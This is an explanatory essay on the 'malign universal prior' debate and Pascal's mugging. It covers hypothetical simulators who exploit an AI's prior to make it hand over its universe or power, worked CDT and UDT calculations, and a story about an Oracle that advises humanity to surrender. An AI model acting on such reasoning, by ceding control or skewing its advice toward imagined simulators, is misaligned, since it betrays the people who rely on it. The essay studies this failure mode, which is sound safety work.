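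Levine and Fudenberg add a qualification for games in which the players don't move at the same time, because observers may then be unable to tell different strategies apart. If merchants could see from a distance that the bridge was dangerous and all stayed at home, and the landowner posted guards only when someone came, nobody would find out what the landowner would have done, so the landowner couldn't build a reputation.

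### Promises that grow with the doubt

An agent can lose to a mugger even if its probabilities are exactly right. *Pascal's mugging*, a topic page on the EA Forum, a website about effective altruism, traces this thought experiment to a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. In his version, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays. Because the number is finite, the problem is separate from the paradoxes of infinity in Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the reward might be infinite.

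In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turns the story into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value, but Pascal replies that he thinks a payment that large is far less likely. This defence is good because his doubt grows with the size of the promise.

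The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks for the probability that he will keep any promise he makes that night, however generous. Pascal answers 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he values 2,000 happy days 2,000 times as much as one. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, with an expected value of 100 happy days. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. Baumann (2009) objects that the mugger names the reward only after Pascal has committed himself to a probability, and so can always make it large enough.

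One reply is that utility should have an upper limit. If no outcome could be worth more than a billion happy days to Pascal, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of the best possible outcome would be worth a ten-millionth of a day, and he would keep his wallet. But the limit protects him only if it is low enough given his probabilities. If he thought the mugger had a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling the truth, a promise of a billion happy days would still be worth a million happy days.

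Another reply changes the prior. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson first suggested this reply, now called a leverage penalty, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Under the penalty, an agent divides the probability that it can decide the fate of a huge number of people by roughly that number, because very few people in such a large population can be in that position. A mugger who threatens 1,000 times as many people then gains nothing, because the probability is 1,000 times smaller. The reply fits Yudkowsky's version better than Bostrom's, in which Pascal would enjoy all the happy days himself.

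Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might rule out such hypotheses even when they are probable enough to take seriously. The penalty is about 60 bits for 10^18 people, which good evidence could overcome, but more than three trillion bits if the number of people has a trillion digits. An agent might then watch the mugger perform one miracle after another and still be practically certain that the threat was empty.

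Without some such penalty, a prior based on program length looks vulnerable, because a short program can specify a gigantic number. Adding a few characters to the program can make the promised number vastly larger while reducing the program's weight by a much smaller factor. But the universal prior assigns probabilities to observations, and it isn't obvious how to turn these into probabilities for the number of people whose lives are at stake.

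Branwen (2009), in *Notes on Pascal's mugging*, separates flaws in an agent's beliefs from the question of how to deal with small chances of very large payoffs. An error of fixed size is a flaw in beliefs. Suppose the right probability for Pascal's mugger was 1 in 10 quintillion, so that Pascal's was 1,000 times too high. Correcting it would cut the value of the promise to a tenth of a happy day, and he would refuse. But the mugger could just as easily promise 1,000 times as many days, which would bring the value back to 100. The buyer of the $1,001,000 ticket can't do this once the agent has the right odds, because the payoff is fixed and the agent will raise its price to $500,500. A later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces the mugger's magical powers with plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect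 it.

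## The simulators' offer, premise by premise

The commenter who disagreed with Wyeth described simulators who profit from an agent's wrong odds between two universes without needing a bet to pay out. They ask the agent to do something for them now, and promise it a reward if it is one of the copies they are running. The commenter's argument, spread over several replies under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, goes like this:

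1. The agent's prior gives some universe k times too much weight.
2. A civilisation in that universe knows this.
3. It runs copies of the agent that can't tell themselves from the original, and rewards the copies that do what it wants.
4. The copies and the original observe the same things, so observation doesn't lower the agent's belief that it is a copy.
5. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected value.

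The agent therefore does what the simulators want. If it is really the original, it gives up its own universe and gets nothing in return.

The commenter thinks that CDT agents are vulnerable too. Such an agent might work out what alien civilisations are like and discover that a typical one makes a provable promise to run trillions of copies of the agent and reward the obedient ones immensely. If the agent deduces that 99.9% of its copies are in such simulations, CDT recommends obeying, because obeying will probably cause it to receive the reward. If the 99.9% is right, nobody has cheated the agent, but the commenter worries about an agent that reaches a figure like this through an error in its prior.

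### The price of a universe

Suppose the agent values its universe at 10 if it is the original and at 0 if it is a copy, because a copy controls only a simulation that somebody else can switch off. The simulators promise a reward worth 15 to any copy that gives up its universe. The correct odds that the agent is a copy are 1 to 1,000, but its prior is wrong by a factor of 1,000, so it gives even odds.

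| | Odds of being a copy | Value of complying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct odds | 1 to 1,000 | 15/1,001 ≈ 0.015 | 10 × 1,000/1,001 ≈ 9.99 |
| The agent's odds | 1 to 1 | 15/2 = 7.5 | 10/2 = 5 |

The agent complies, and by the correct odds it loses about 9.98.

It will comply whenever the reward multiplied by its odds of being a copy is more than its universe is worth. The simulators therefore have to offer at least

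lowest reward = value of the universe ÷ odds of being a copy

With the correct odds, the price is 10 ÷ (1/1,000), or 10,000. With the agent's odds, it is 10. The error divides the price by k, so each bit of error halves it.

The error doesn't always change what the agent does. With a reward of 15, it does so only if the correct odds of being a copy are between 1 to 1,500 and 2 to 3. Below that range, the agent will refuse even with inflated odds, and above it, an agent with the right prior would accept too. Underestimating the odds can also lead to a bad choice. If the correct odds are 1,000 to 1 but the agent gives even odds, it will turn down a reward of 9, although by the correct odds accepting is worth about 8.99 and refusing about 0.01.

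The simulators need a reason to make the offer. Suppose they lose 15 by giving the reward and value the agent's universe at 10, as the agent does. By the agent's weights, they would lose ½ × 15 to gain ½ × 10, an expected net loss of 2.5. By the correct weights, they lose 0.001 × 15 = 0.015 and gain 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. So they need to have a better prior than the agent's and to care about a universe they know they aren't in. Simulators who follow CDT would count only the loss of 15.

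Wyeth lists these and other demands on the simulators. Their universe has to be simple enough to have much weight in the universal prior, and it has to produce intelligent life fairly quickly. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. They also need a lot of computing power, and may have to coordinate with other simulators who want different things. The agent must also be able to reason about the simulators.

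The commenter replies that these obstacles amount to two conditions. First, the simulators' resources, multiplied by the prior weight of their universe (which the agent overestimates), must be about as large as the agent's. Second, at least some of the simulators must follow something like UDT and have a better prior than the agent. The commenter grants that this makes the scam uncertain but doesn't find that very reassuring.

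Because the weights add up to 1, a prior that gives too little weight to the agent's own universe must give too much to others. But the excess might go to universes with nobody in them, or to ones whose inhabitants have no interest in simulating anyone. The commenter is therefore too quick to conclude that a prior wrong by a few orders of magnitude very likely favours some civilisation that can exploit it.

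### Whether a trillion copies weigh more than one

The commenter's simulators get their influence over a CDT agent by running many copies of it. Wei Dai argued that each of a trillion simulations should have roughly the same weight as the original, so that together they overwhelm it. Wyeth quotes this reply and objects that a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of an agent doesn't get a trillion times the weight it would have had with one.

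Under the universal prior, a copy's weight depends on how many bits it takes to point to it. Suppose the two universes take equally many bits to describe, and pointing to the original agent takes another 60. If pointing to each copy also takes 60 bits, then each copy weighs as much as the original, and a trillion of them weigh a trillion times as much, as Dai says. But suppose the simulators keep all the copies in one building. If it takes 60 bits to point to the building, it takes about 40 more to pick out one copy from the trillion. Each copy then has about a trillionth of the original's weight, and all of them together weigh about as much as the original. A single copy in the building would also weigh about that much, because pointing to it wouldn't take the extra 40 bits.

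Wyeth's objection therefore doesn't stop simulators who can find a suitable place to run their simulation. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi notes that they might run just one simulation, in a place within their universe that takes very few bits to describe. The dispute over the universal prior is partly about whether any such place takes fewer bits to locate than the original agent.

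Many people count copies more simply, giving each one the same probability, so the number of copies matters enormously. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi considers minds that believe they live in the millennium when their species either spreads to many planets or dies out. He says that even if the chance is only one in a billion that an advanced civilisation spends a billionth of its resources on simulating such minds, the simulated ones vastly outweigh the real ones.

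In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues examine the principle behind this way of counting. A "center", in their terms, is a particular person at a particular time in a particular world. Their principle of Center Indifference requires the prior to give equal probability to any two centers in the same world. An agent that accepts it can't believe both that most centers with its evidence are deceived and that it is probably an ordinary observer. It has to doubt the theory that predicts the deceived centers, or conclude that it is deceived too.

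This has odd consequences. Suppose people start developing technology to keep brains in vats and feed them false experiences, and it looks very likely to succeed. As Dogramaci and colleagues point out, someone who accepts Center Indifference and is sure they are not being deceived should be confident that the technology will fail or that humanity will end first. Similarly, an agent sure that it is not a copy would have to conclude that the simulators would never run many copies, however good their computers looked.

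Dogramaci and colleagues consider an alternative, Center Bias, which gives a deceived center less probability than an undeceived one in the same world. They express the bias as a discount factor. Suppose a world contains one original and 1,000 copies, and the agent counts copies as deceived. Under indifference, the odds that it is a copy are 1,000 to 1. A discount factor of 1/1,000 makes the odds even. But simulators who know the discount can restore the odds to 1,000 to 1 by running a million copies.

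The bias also conflicts with ordinary beliefs about chance. In one case from the draft, an undeceived person is in a green room on Monday and dies at the end of the day. Someone then tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, another undeceived person comes into existence in a green room on Tuesday. If it lands heads, the Tuesday person is in a white room under green light, and so is deceived about its colour. Nobody else ever exists.

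On Monday, before the coin is tossed, heads and tails should look equally likely, which fixes the relative weights. With a discount factor of 1/1,000, the two Monday centers and the undeceived Tuesday center each have a weight of 1, and the deceived Tuesday center has 0.001. The prior probability of heads is then 1.001/3.001, or about 33%, although the coin is fair. If we insist on a prior of 50% instead, someone who learns that it is Monday must assign a 67% chance of heads to a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Dogramaci and colleagues find that the bias also violates the principle of reflection, which roughly requires people's present beliefs to match what they expect to believe later.

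Both principles compare centers within one world. They apply directly to the simulators' offer only if the agent's universe and the simulators' universe both exist as parts of one larger world. If only one of the two exists, the agent first has to decide how likely each is to be the real one, and neither principle provides a way to do that.

### Broken promises and lasting threats

The claim that observation can't help the agent is true only while the agent would observe the same things in the simulators' universe as in its own. Wyeth points out that the observations differ once a promised reward fails to arrive. If the simulators always deliver the reward promptly, an agent that complies and receives nothing knows at once that it is the original.

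How much the agent loses in learning this depends on how the simulators arrange the deal. If they asked for the universe in ten equal parts, with a reward of 1.5 immediately after each, the agent would hand over the first part, receive nothing and keep the other nine, losing 1 instead of 10. The commenter replies that the simulators can demand something irreversible before giving any reward, such as asking the agent to build a copy of one of them and hand over all its power. The agent would compare 7.5 with 5, give everything away and discover its mistake afterwards.

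The simulators can't solve the problem of trust by giving the reward in advance. If copies received the reward first, an original that hadn't received it would know it was the original and would refuse. An agent that never acts before it is rewarded is therefore safe from this offer, but by its own odds it gives up an expected 7.5 to keep 5.

Wyeth notes that threats may stay credible for longer than promises, because the punishment might only come if the agent disobeys. Suppose the simulators demand a tenth of the universe each day and threaten any copy with a loss of 15 the first time it refuses. At even odds, the agent values refusing on the first day at ½ × 10 − ½ × 15, or −2.5, so it hands over the first tenth. It expected no punishment for obeying, whether or not it is a copy, so its odds stay even when none comes. The value of refusing then falls each day because there is less left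 to save. After ten days the agent has given up everything without learning anything, much like the agent that obeys its dogma for fear of hell. By the correct odds, refusing on the first day was worth about 9.98.

The simulators may also interfere with a simulation after an important decision, perhaps to reward or punish it. An agent that keeps making important decisions without seeing any interference gets some evidence that it isn't in a simulation of that kind. Wyeth thinks it should eventually become sure of this, because short descriptions can pick out only a limited number of moments, so the moments when the simulators might interfere must become rare. But the number of bits needed to specify a moment grows very slowly, so he grants that fear of the simulators might influence the agent for many years, especially around important decisions.

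Dai describes how the simulators can keep their influence over time. Suppose they run 1,000 copies and, after each important decision, interfere with half of those they haven't yet interfered with. After ten decisions, only about one copy will remember no interference, and the agent will have gained the 10 bits of evidence it needs to correct an error factor of 1,000. But the simulators can switch off each simulation some time after interfering with it, and use the computer to run a new copy that starts with the agent's uneventful history up to that point. There are then always 1,000 copies that remember no interference, so the agent's uneventful past isn't evidence against its being one of them.

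### Guessing what the simulators want

An agent that thinks it is probably a copy still has to work out what the simulators want. Another commenter on Wyeth's post thinks this step of the argument is invalid, because the simulation hypothesis is compatible with any observation and the agent therefore can't infer the simulators' values from being in a simulation. Wyeth replies that if there is only one simulating universe, the universal prior will predict its inhabitants' values, though the calculation may be difficult in practice. If there are several and they fail to coordinate, their values may still have enough in common to push the agent in one direction.

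The surer the agent is of being a copy, the less it has to know about what the simulators want. Suppose some simulators will give 15 to a copy that surrenders its universe, while others will give 15 to a copy that keeps it. Let q be the share of the copies' weight that belongs to simulators who want surrender. At even odds of being a copy, surrendering is worth ½ × 15q and keeping the universe is worth ½ × 15(1 − q) + ½ × 10, so the agent surrenders only if q is more than five-sixths. But if the prior error puts its odds of being a copy at 1,000 to 1, its own universe hardly counts. It will then surrender if q is more than about 50.03%, which means that thinking surrender even slightly more likely to be what the simulators want is enough to decide its choice.

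Matolcsi expects that a superintelligent AI could do at least that well. It could run its own simulations to learn something about which values are common, and he thinks even a little information is enough for the argument. He also argues that all simulators, whatever their values, would benefit if people ceded power to an AI whose job was to estimate the values of possible simulators and serve them. A critic under his post replies that the simulators might just as well be future humans who have already won and are running simulations to push the AI the other way. Another doubts that any amount of computing power would reveal the simulators' values, because running more computers is useful for almost any goal.

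These doubts are a problem for simulators who rely on the agent to guess their wishes, but less so in the commenter's example, where the agent can work out what the civilisation is like and verify its promise. To do this, the agent has to be extremely capable, yet it also has to be unable to see what is wrong with its own prior.

### CDT, UDT and universes already ruled out

Wyeth's original answer was that a CDT agent "pays rent" only to the universe it believes it is in. This protects it from simulators who make a mistake. Suppose the original agent sees a mark on the wall that the simulators forgot to include in their simulations. It then assigns zero probability to being a simulated copy. Under CDT, keeping the universe is now worth 10 and giving it up is worth nothing, so the agent refuses to give it up.

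A UDT agent may comply even after it sees the mark. Suppose the simulators can predict what it would do, and will provide 15 in their own universe if it would give up its universe after seeing the mark. The agent gave the two universes equal weight at the start, so complying scores ½ × 15 = 7.5 and refusing scores ½ × 10 = 5, as before. The simulators no longer need copies that the agent can't distinguish from itself, and no observation can help the agent.

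The commenter argues that many good copies can get the same result from a CDT agent. A UDT agent overvalues the offer, while a CDT agent overestimates the probability that it is in a simulation. Wyeth objects to calling the second case an acausal trade, since the agent just believes that it may be in a simulation. The commenter regards it as the simplest kind of acausal trade and the only one that can influence a CDT agent. Whatever the case is called, the calculation is the same for both agents as long as the copies are perfect. If the copies are imperfect or a promise comes due, only the CDT agent changes its mind.

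Wyeth developed his case against UDT three months later, in *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* (2025). He begins with an example in which UDT does well. A perfect predictor tosses a coin and offers the agent $10 if it lands tails. On heads, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have turned down the $10 on tails. If the coin is fair, a policy of turning down the $10 is worth $500 on average, and a policy of taking it is worth $5. An agent that knew about the arrangement before the toss would want to commit to turning down the $10.

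An error factor of 1,000 reverses this. If the correct odds on heads are 1 to 1,000 but are even under the agent's prior, turning down the $10 is really worth about $1 and taking it is worth about $9.99. A CDT agent that sees tails will take the money whatever its prior was, while a UDT agent will turn it down even if it clearly sees tails. Wyeth also asks what the agent should do if the predictor instead demands $10 on tails, then keeps returning to demand another $10 because of the same toss.

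Defenders of UDT argue that if an agent built on another decision theory would choose to turn itself into a UDT agent, its designers might as well have used UDT from the start. Wyeth accepts that a sufficiently powerful agent would make this change for its future decisions, but he sees no strong reason for it to undo the updates it has already made. An agent that follows UDT from the moment it is switched on gives up some resources for the sake of universes that its designers already know are not their own. Its prior "never washes out", and Wyeth considers this an alignment failure even if the agent becomes powerful enough to bear the loss.

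He recommends building agents that keep updating at least until they know more than people do. Designers could prevent them from changing their own code until then, or try to build agents that don't want to change it. He suggests that people tempted to follow UDT themselves start from reasonably recent beliefs, such as everything they know now.

This advice would save the agent that saw the mark, because that agent would have ruled out being a copy before it stopped updating. It would not help an agent whose copies are perfect, because that agent's odds of being a copy would stay the same however long it updated before adopting UDT.

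### Refusing so that simulation doesn't pay

One commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that an agent could protect itself by refusing to do what such simulators want. Running copies takes resources, so the simulators would do it only if they expected to influence the agent. An agent that decides without taking them into account should therefore assign zero probability to being one of their copies. On this reasoning, refusing is worth the full 10, because the agent can be sure it is the original, while complying is worth 7.5.

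This works well against threats. With the agent's even weights, a policy of giving in to the threat of a loss of 15 scores 0. A policy of refusing scores ½ × 10 = 5 if the simulators predict the refusal and so don't run the copies. It scores −2.5 if they run the copies and carry out the punishment anyway, so the agent has to be fairly confident that they won't.

The policy of refusing is harder to justify when the simulators promise a reward. If the agent refuses and they run no copies, it keeps a universe worth 10 but loses the chance of getting 15 in the simulators' universe. Because its prior gives the two universes equal weight, UDT still scores refusing at 5 and complying at 7.5. The agent would be turning down what looks like a good trade, and it can tell that the trade is bad only if it already has more accurate odds than its prior provides.

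Another participant objects that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and those beliefs come from the prior. It can't decide to ignore its beliefs on the grounds that they are adversarial, because that conclusion is also a belief. The agent also might not notice that simulators are involved. Its model of the world might just start to predict that almost everything it could do will have terrible results. A policy of refusing simulators doesn't help an agent that doesn't know they are behind its predictions.

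The first commenter replies that beliefs can depend on the decision the agent is considering. For example, an agent playing against a perfect predictor can consider its own choice when estimating what the predictor has done. But the commenter admits that nobody has yet made the reasoning this requires precise. Until someone does, the refusal policy offers little protection to an agent that has to calculate what to do from a prior it can't question.

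### The Oracle that advised surrender

Matolcsi tells a story in which simulators manipulate a machine that has no goals they could help it achieve. Humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts the results of decisions. When a neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, people ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they fight, and how likely if they give in. By any normal calculation humanity would win the war, and the aliens' demands are burdensome and unjust.

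But the Oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because simulating a lone Oracle at an important moment takes few resources and somebody might do it millions of times. It estimates that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. These simulators would want Oracles in real universes to favour the aliens, so they would show a simulated Oracle a satisfied President if it advised surrender and a dissatisfied one if it advised war. The Oracle therefore predicts that advising surrender is more likely to please the President, and people follow its advice.

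A farmer whose land has gone to the aliens asks the Oracle why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence its predictions. That detail gives him good reason to doubt that he is in such a simulation. The Oracle agrees that this would be a valid point if he existed beyond the one sentence it has heard from him. The farmer and the Oracle have different evidence about whether they are in a simulation, so the Oracle's probabilities are a poor guide for the people who rely on them.

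Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was to ask for a probability at all, and that people should instead weight the probability of each situation by how much their decision matters in it. A war in a real universe may decide the future of whole regions of space, while a war in a simulation affects only the small amount of resources the simulators have set aside for it. If the odds are 1,000 to 1 that people are in a simulation, but their decision matters a million times as much if they are not, then the real case counts 1,000 times as much as the simulated one, and they should fight.

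He applies the same reasoning to himself. While writing the post, he thinks there is a decent chance he is in a short simulation that will end when he finishes, perhaps with a thank-you message in the sky. But he wouldn't bet $100 on seeing the message, because he could win only if the world were about to end, which would make the money worthless. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he says he mostly acts as if he were outside a simulation.

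The remedy works against simulators who can only control what the Oracle sees, but it still relies on the prior. In the example with a million times as much at stake, if the prior overstated the odds of simulation by a further factor of 1,000, those odds would rise to a million to 1 and the two cases would carry equal weight. The remedy also doesn't help against the offer of 15. That agent already weights its probabilities by the stakes, because it counts its universe as worth nothing if it is a copy. It complies because the simulators promise something valuable in their own universe.

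Matolcsi acknowledges in a footnote that rewards in the simulators' universe might be very large. He doesn't think this changes the picture much, because he expects decisions made outside simulations to matter far more overall. Still, he doesn't want to ignore simulators completely. He would like to make reasonable deals with them in which humanity gets a fair share of the value.

A commenter under Matolcsi's post suggests giving the Oracle the goal of answering accurately only for its makers in the real universe, so that it doesn't care how well it predicts inside a simulation. The equivalent in the trade would be an agent that places no value on rewards it receives as a copy. For that agent, complying would be worth nothing and refusing would be worth 5, so it would refuse and keep its universe. It would also turn down every honest offer of this kind, including those that are good by the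 correct odds.

### Idealised agents and real ones

Wyeth pointed out to the original commenter that anyone who worries that many priors give simulations too much weight presumably doesn't give them that much weight, and so should be able to avoid the problem. The commenter then conceded that they had been discussing different things. Wyeth had asked whether the universal prior would be malign in practice, and the commenter agreed with him about real AI systems and people. The commenter agreed because a real superintelligence won't be a simple Bayesian reasoner with a prior it can never change, not because of the obstacles facing the simulators.

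The commenter expects the first superintelligent systems to use rough heuristics, like human common sense, and to ignore such offers for the same reasons people do. Later systems might adopt a formal decision theory, but only after thinking through malign priors and every similar puzzle people could invent. The commenter offers no evidence for this prediction beyond the comparison with people.

Some comments on Matolcsi's post give more specific reasons to expect it. One argues that training rewards a system for what works during training, when serving hypothetical simulators would gain it nothing. Another says that if an AI took such reasoning seriously, anyone could talk it into anything, so companies would train that tendency out of their products long before they built a superintelligence. Matolcsi agrees that training won't produce an Oracle like his and calls the story mostly a fun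 thought experiment.

The commenter did not withdraw the argument about an ideal agent that can never revise its prior. Simulators can cheat such an agent even if it knows that they think they are cheating it, because by its own odds they are mistaken.

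## Whether the universal prior contains such an error

The simulators in the commenter's argument need an agent whose prior overrates their universe. Christiano claims that the universal prior does this because of how it measures simplicity, not because of an unlucky choice of programming language. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds rough numbers. Some steps in Christiano's argument follow from the definition of the prior, but the decisive one compares the lengths of two programs that nobody has written, and people who have tried to estimate those lengths have reached opposite conclusions.

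### Programs with somebody inside

The shortest way to write a program can be indirect. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python that deletes every letter or digit unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Text in quotation marks is exempt, and Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. A program of 1,000 letters would take 10,000 characters to write directly, but only 1,044 with exec. The shortest version of nearly every program would therefore use exec. If the new language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, these programs would bypass them.

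The universal prior may contain a similar shortcut. Suppose an agent uses it to predict what a certain person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room, another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates the whole universe from the beginning and then finds the person in it. The prior gives shorter programs more weight, regardless of how long they run, and the third may be the shortest of these. A program that simulates only the Earth has to describe how its electrons are arranged, and Steiner estimates that there are about 10^51 of them. The laws and starting conditions of the whole universe might take only a few hundred bits to describe. A fourth program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and write down what the person types.

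These inhabitants, the simulators, work out the laws of their universe and notice that a short program describes them. They infer that programs which run their universe and read digits from some easily described place in it have substantial weight in the prior. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could move the iron could choose what this program prints. The program is too long to matter, so the simulators would look for places with shorter descriptions. They would then search other universes for agents who rely on the prior for important decisions. They would use the chosen place to write everything such an agent has observed, followed by a false continuation that would lead the agent to do what they want.

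The program that reads this place has matched all the agent's observations, so the agent can't eliminate it. The program contains only a universe and a place to read. The universe's inhabitants decide when to deceive the agent, and their decision adds nothing to the program's length. A program that had to contain the date of the change, as a definition of "grue" does, would be longer than one that only predicts correctly.

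The dispute is about whether programs like this one outweigh the plain program, which simulates our universe and reads the agent's observations directly. The existence of such programs isn't a problem in itself, because every program has some weight in the prior.

### Xu's figures

Xu suggests numbers for several of the steps and says they are guesses. Xu's example of a simple universe is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers who compete to write short programs have written it in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the 6-byte version, which a friend says contains only about 4 bytes of information. Another 8 bytes specify a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square, and about 2 bytes specify which cell to read and how often.

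| Quantity | Xu's guess | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| A universe that produces agents, with a place to read | perhaps 16 bytes, within a range of 10 to 1,000 | 80 to 8,000 |
| What an agent has observed by the time of an important decision | at least a million bytes | 8 million |
| Gain from targeting favourable versions of the prior | a factor of a million to a billion | 20 to 30 |
| Gain from targeting important decisions | a factor of 1,000 | 10 |

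The size of the starting pattern is especially speculative. Xu cites patterns of 10 or 12 cells that grow forever or copy themselves, but nobody has shown that any pattern in a square that small leads to intelligent life.

The comparison with a million bytes also understates the penalty for describing the simulators' universe. Both programs have to account for everything the agent has observed, so their relative weight depends only on the difference in their lengths. If one is 1,000 bytes longer, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^8,000, even if both are about a million bytes long. The simulators' program therefore has to save as many bits elsewhere as it uses to describe their universe.

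Targeting provides some of the reduction in bits that the simulators need. They ignore universes and decisions that don't interest them, so they choose the agent from a shorter list than the plain program does. If one version of the prior in a billion favours their universe and one decision in 1,000 is important, ignoring the rest multiplies the weight of each remaining target by a trillion, or about 40 bits. But even Xu's smallest universe takes 80 bits to specify. If the two programs otherwise use the same number of bits to find the agent, the odds are still about a trillion to 1 against the simulators, so they need a further reduction.

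### Two ways to find a planet

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a reply in which Wei Dai compares the two lengths. K(X) is the length of the shortest program that produces X, and K(X | Y) is the length of the shortest program that produces X when Y is already available.

Real planet: K(laws) + K(its universe's starting conditions | laws) + K(pointer to the planet | both)

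Simulated planet: K(laws) + K(the simulators' starting conditions | laws) + K(pointer to the simulation | both)

Dai assumes that both universes have the same laws and that the simulators build a physical replica of the planet, with hidden nanobots to alter crucial events. The laws therefore add the same length to both descriptions. The simulators' history, technology and intentions add no length, because they follow from their universe's starting conditions. Nobody has calculated any of these lengths, but if the starting conditions and the pointers are about equally long in both cases, the prior gives a simulated planet about as much weight as the real one.

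Dai also has to assume that civilisations that reach our stage go on to run such simulations fairly often. He expects the number of simulations to make up for the civilisations that run none. That number won't help if Wyeth is right that a trillion copies need not weigh more than one.

Wyeth considers simulators whose laws of physics differ from ours. Their program has to contain their physics and still find our planet, and at first he thought this made it too long to compete with the plain program. He now thinks the simulators have one advantage, because they only want to influence decision-makers and so choose among planets with life, while the plain program's pointer also has to exclude stars and dust clouds. Wyeth isn't sure whether this saves more bits than the simulators' physics adds, but he argues that it can't save many more, because a universe full of intelligent life is a short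 way to describe intelligence.

For example, suppose our universe takes 400 bits to specify in either program. The plain program needs another 100 bits to pick out the agent from everything in that universe. The simulators' program needs 60 bits for their own universe and the place where they write, and 30 bits to pick out the agent from the decision-makers who interest them. The plain program totals 500 bits and the simulators' program 490, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in the simulators' favour. If their universe and location took 80 bits instead of 60, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 against them. That 20-bit change is equivalent to two or three typed characters, and the real numbers are uncertain by far more than that.

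### What the prior leaves out

In this example, the simulators save 70 bits because they consider only decision-makers worth influencing. An agent with the universal prior doesn't start with that restriction. Wyeth says that such an agent wouldn't expect to be "running on a computer". It would be surprised that its data come from a robot's camera instead of the inside of a star, and the simulators' existence would explain this. But anyone who makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so this shouldn't be surprising.

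He compares the reasoning to an argument for God. The argument is that you are unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the world and takes an interest in you. If so, you should find out what that being wants, in case it overturns the natural order to punish you.

An agent that took its own existence as a decision-maker into account from the start would give the plain program the same 70 bits. The odds would then be 2^60 to 1 in favour of the plain program, so the universal prior would be wrong by a factor of 2^70. If the error factor were only 1,000, as in the other examples, the simulators could benefit only if their universe took fewer than 10 bits to specify.

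Christiano gave a broader diagnosis in 2020. An intelligent being that knew nothing about its world could still do a lot of reasoning before it saw any data. It could set aside hypotheses that fail to explain why it exists or that make its choices irrelevant. This would rule out most programs and leave more weight for the others. The universal prior doesn't include this reasoning directly. But because of dominance, it gives some weight to every prior that a computer can calculate, including the priors of beings who have already done the reasoning. The roundabout program outweighs the direct one if

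bits needed to specify such a being < bits that the being's better prior saves on the data

The agent would then be relying on somebody else's judgement. Christiano worries about this because beings with many different goals would have a reason to predict well while someone could check their predictions, but might stop predicting well once nobody could check. He proposes giving the agent the better prior from the start.

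Wyeth used to think that the universal prior contained no error of this kind. On that view, if sound reasoning gives substantial weight to simulators, then people should take them seriously too, and there is no attack. The diagnosis partly answers this by identifying something that the agent's builders know and its prior leaves out, which makes the prior wrong by their considered judgement. But it doesn't show that a corrected prior would favour the plain program. Christiano himself thinks that most people like us are in simulations if everyone counts equally, but is unsure whether this holds under a more realistic measure.

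The size of the error also depends on the rule that turns physical events into observations. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, divides a hypothesis into a complete physics, a pointer to a region of space and time, and a "bridge" that turns events in that region into observations. ("SI" stands for Solomonoff induction, or prediction with the universal prior.) If the observer is a computer, the bridge may have to interpret electrical components as logic gates, the gates as machine code and the code as a program, and each layer makes the bridge longer.

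The post is mainly about whether this counts against the view that consciousness is a kind of computation. It mentions malign priors as one reason to be cautious about treating Solomonoff induction as a standard of rational belief. Its author suspects that a simple rule determines when a physical object carries out a computation, but knows of no accepted solution and admits that the correct rule might be uncomputable. The plain program may therefore contain a part whose length nobody can estimate. The simulators can keep this part short by recording the observations in a form that is easy to read.

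A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates the mistake with a story. Wizards summon the Holy One, a mind of godlike intelligence, to save their world. She soon understands the world's physics and finds no sign of a simulation. But she wonders why she is the Holy One and not a wizard or a clump of seawater. Simulators would be especially interested in the Holy One, so their existence would explain her position, though nothing else. She estimates what they want and sets out to do it. The reviewer thinks any sufficiently powerful reasoner could make this mistake, whatever its prior, if it prefers simple explanations and its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations.

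### Estimates that disagree

Steiner tried to estimate the lengths himself. He had expected the prior to be fairly harmless because there would be too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple ones to manipulate them. His plain program specifies a universe in perhaps a few hundred bits, describes the observer, and uses a code to pick out this observer from all similar ones. The description might take a few thousand bits for a simple computer, or about 10^8 for the functional part of a person's DNA. The code could also take about 10^8 bits if the universe has many quantum branches, because someone who listens to a Geiger counter's random clicks for a few years will hear about that many bits.

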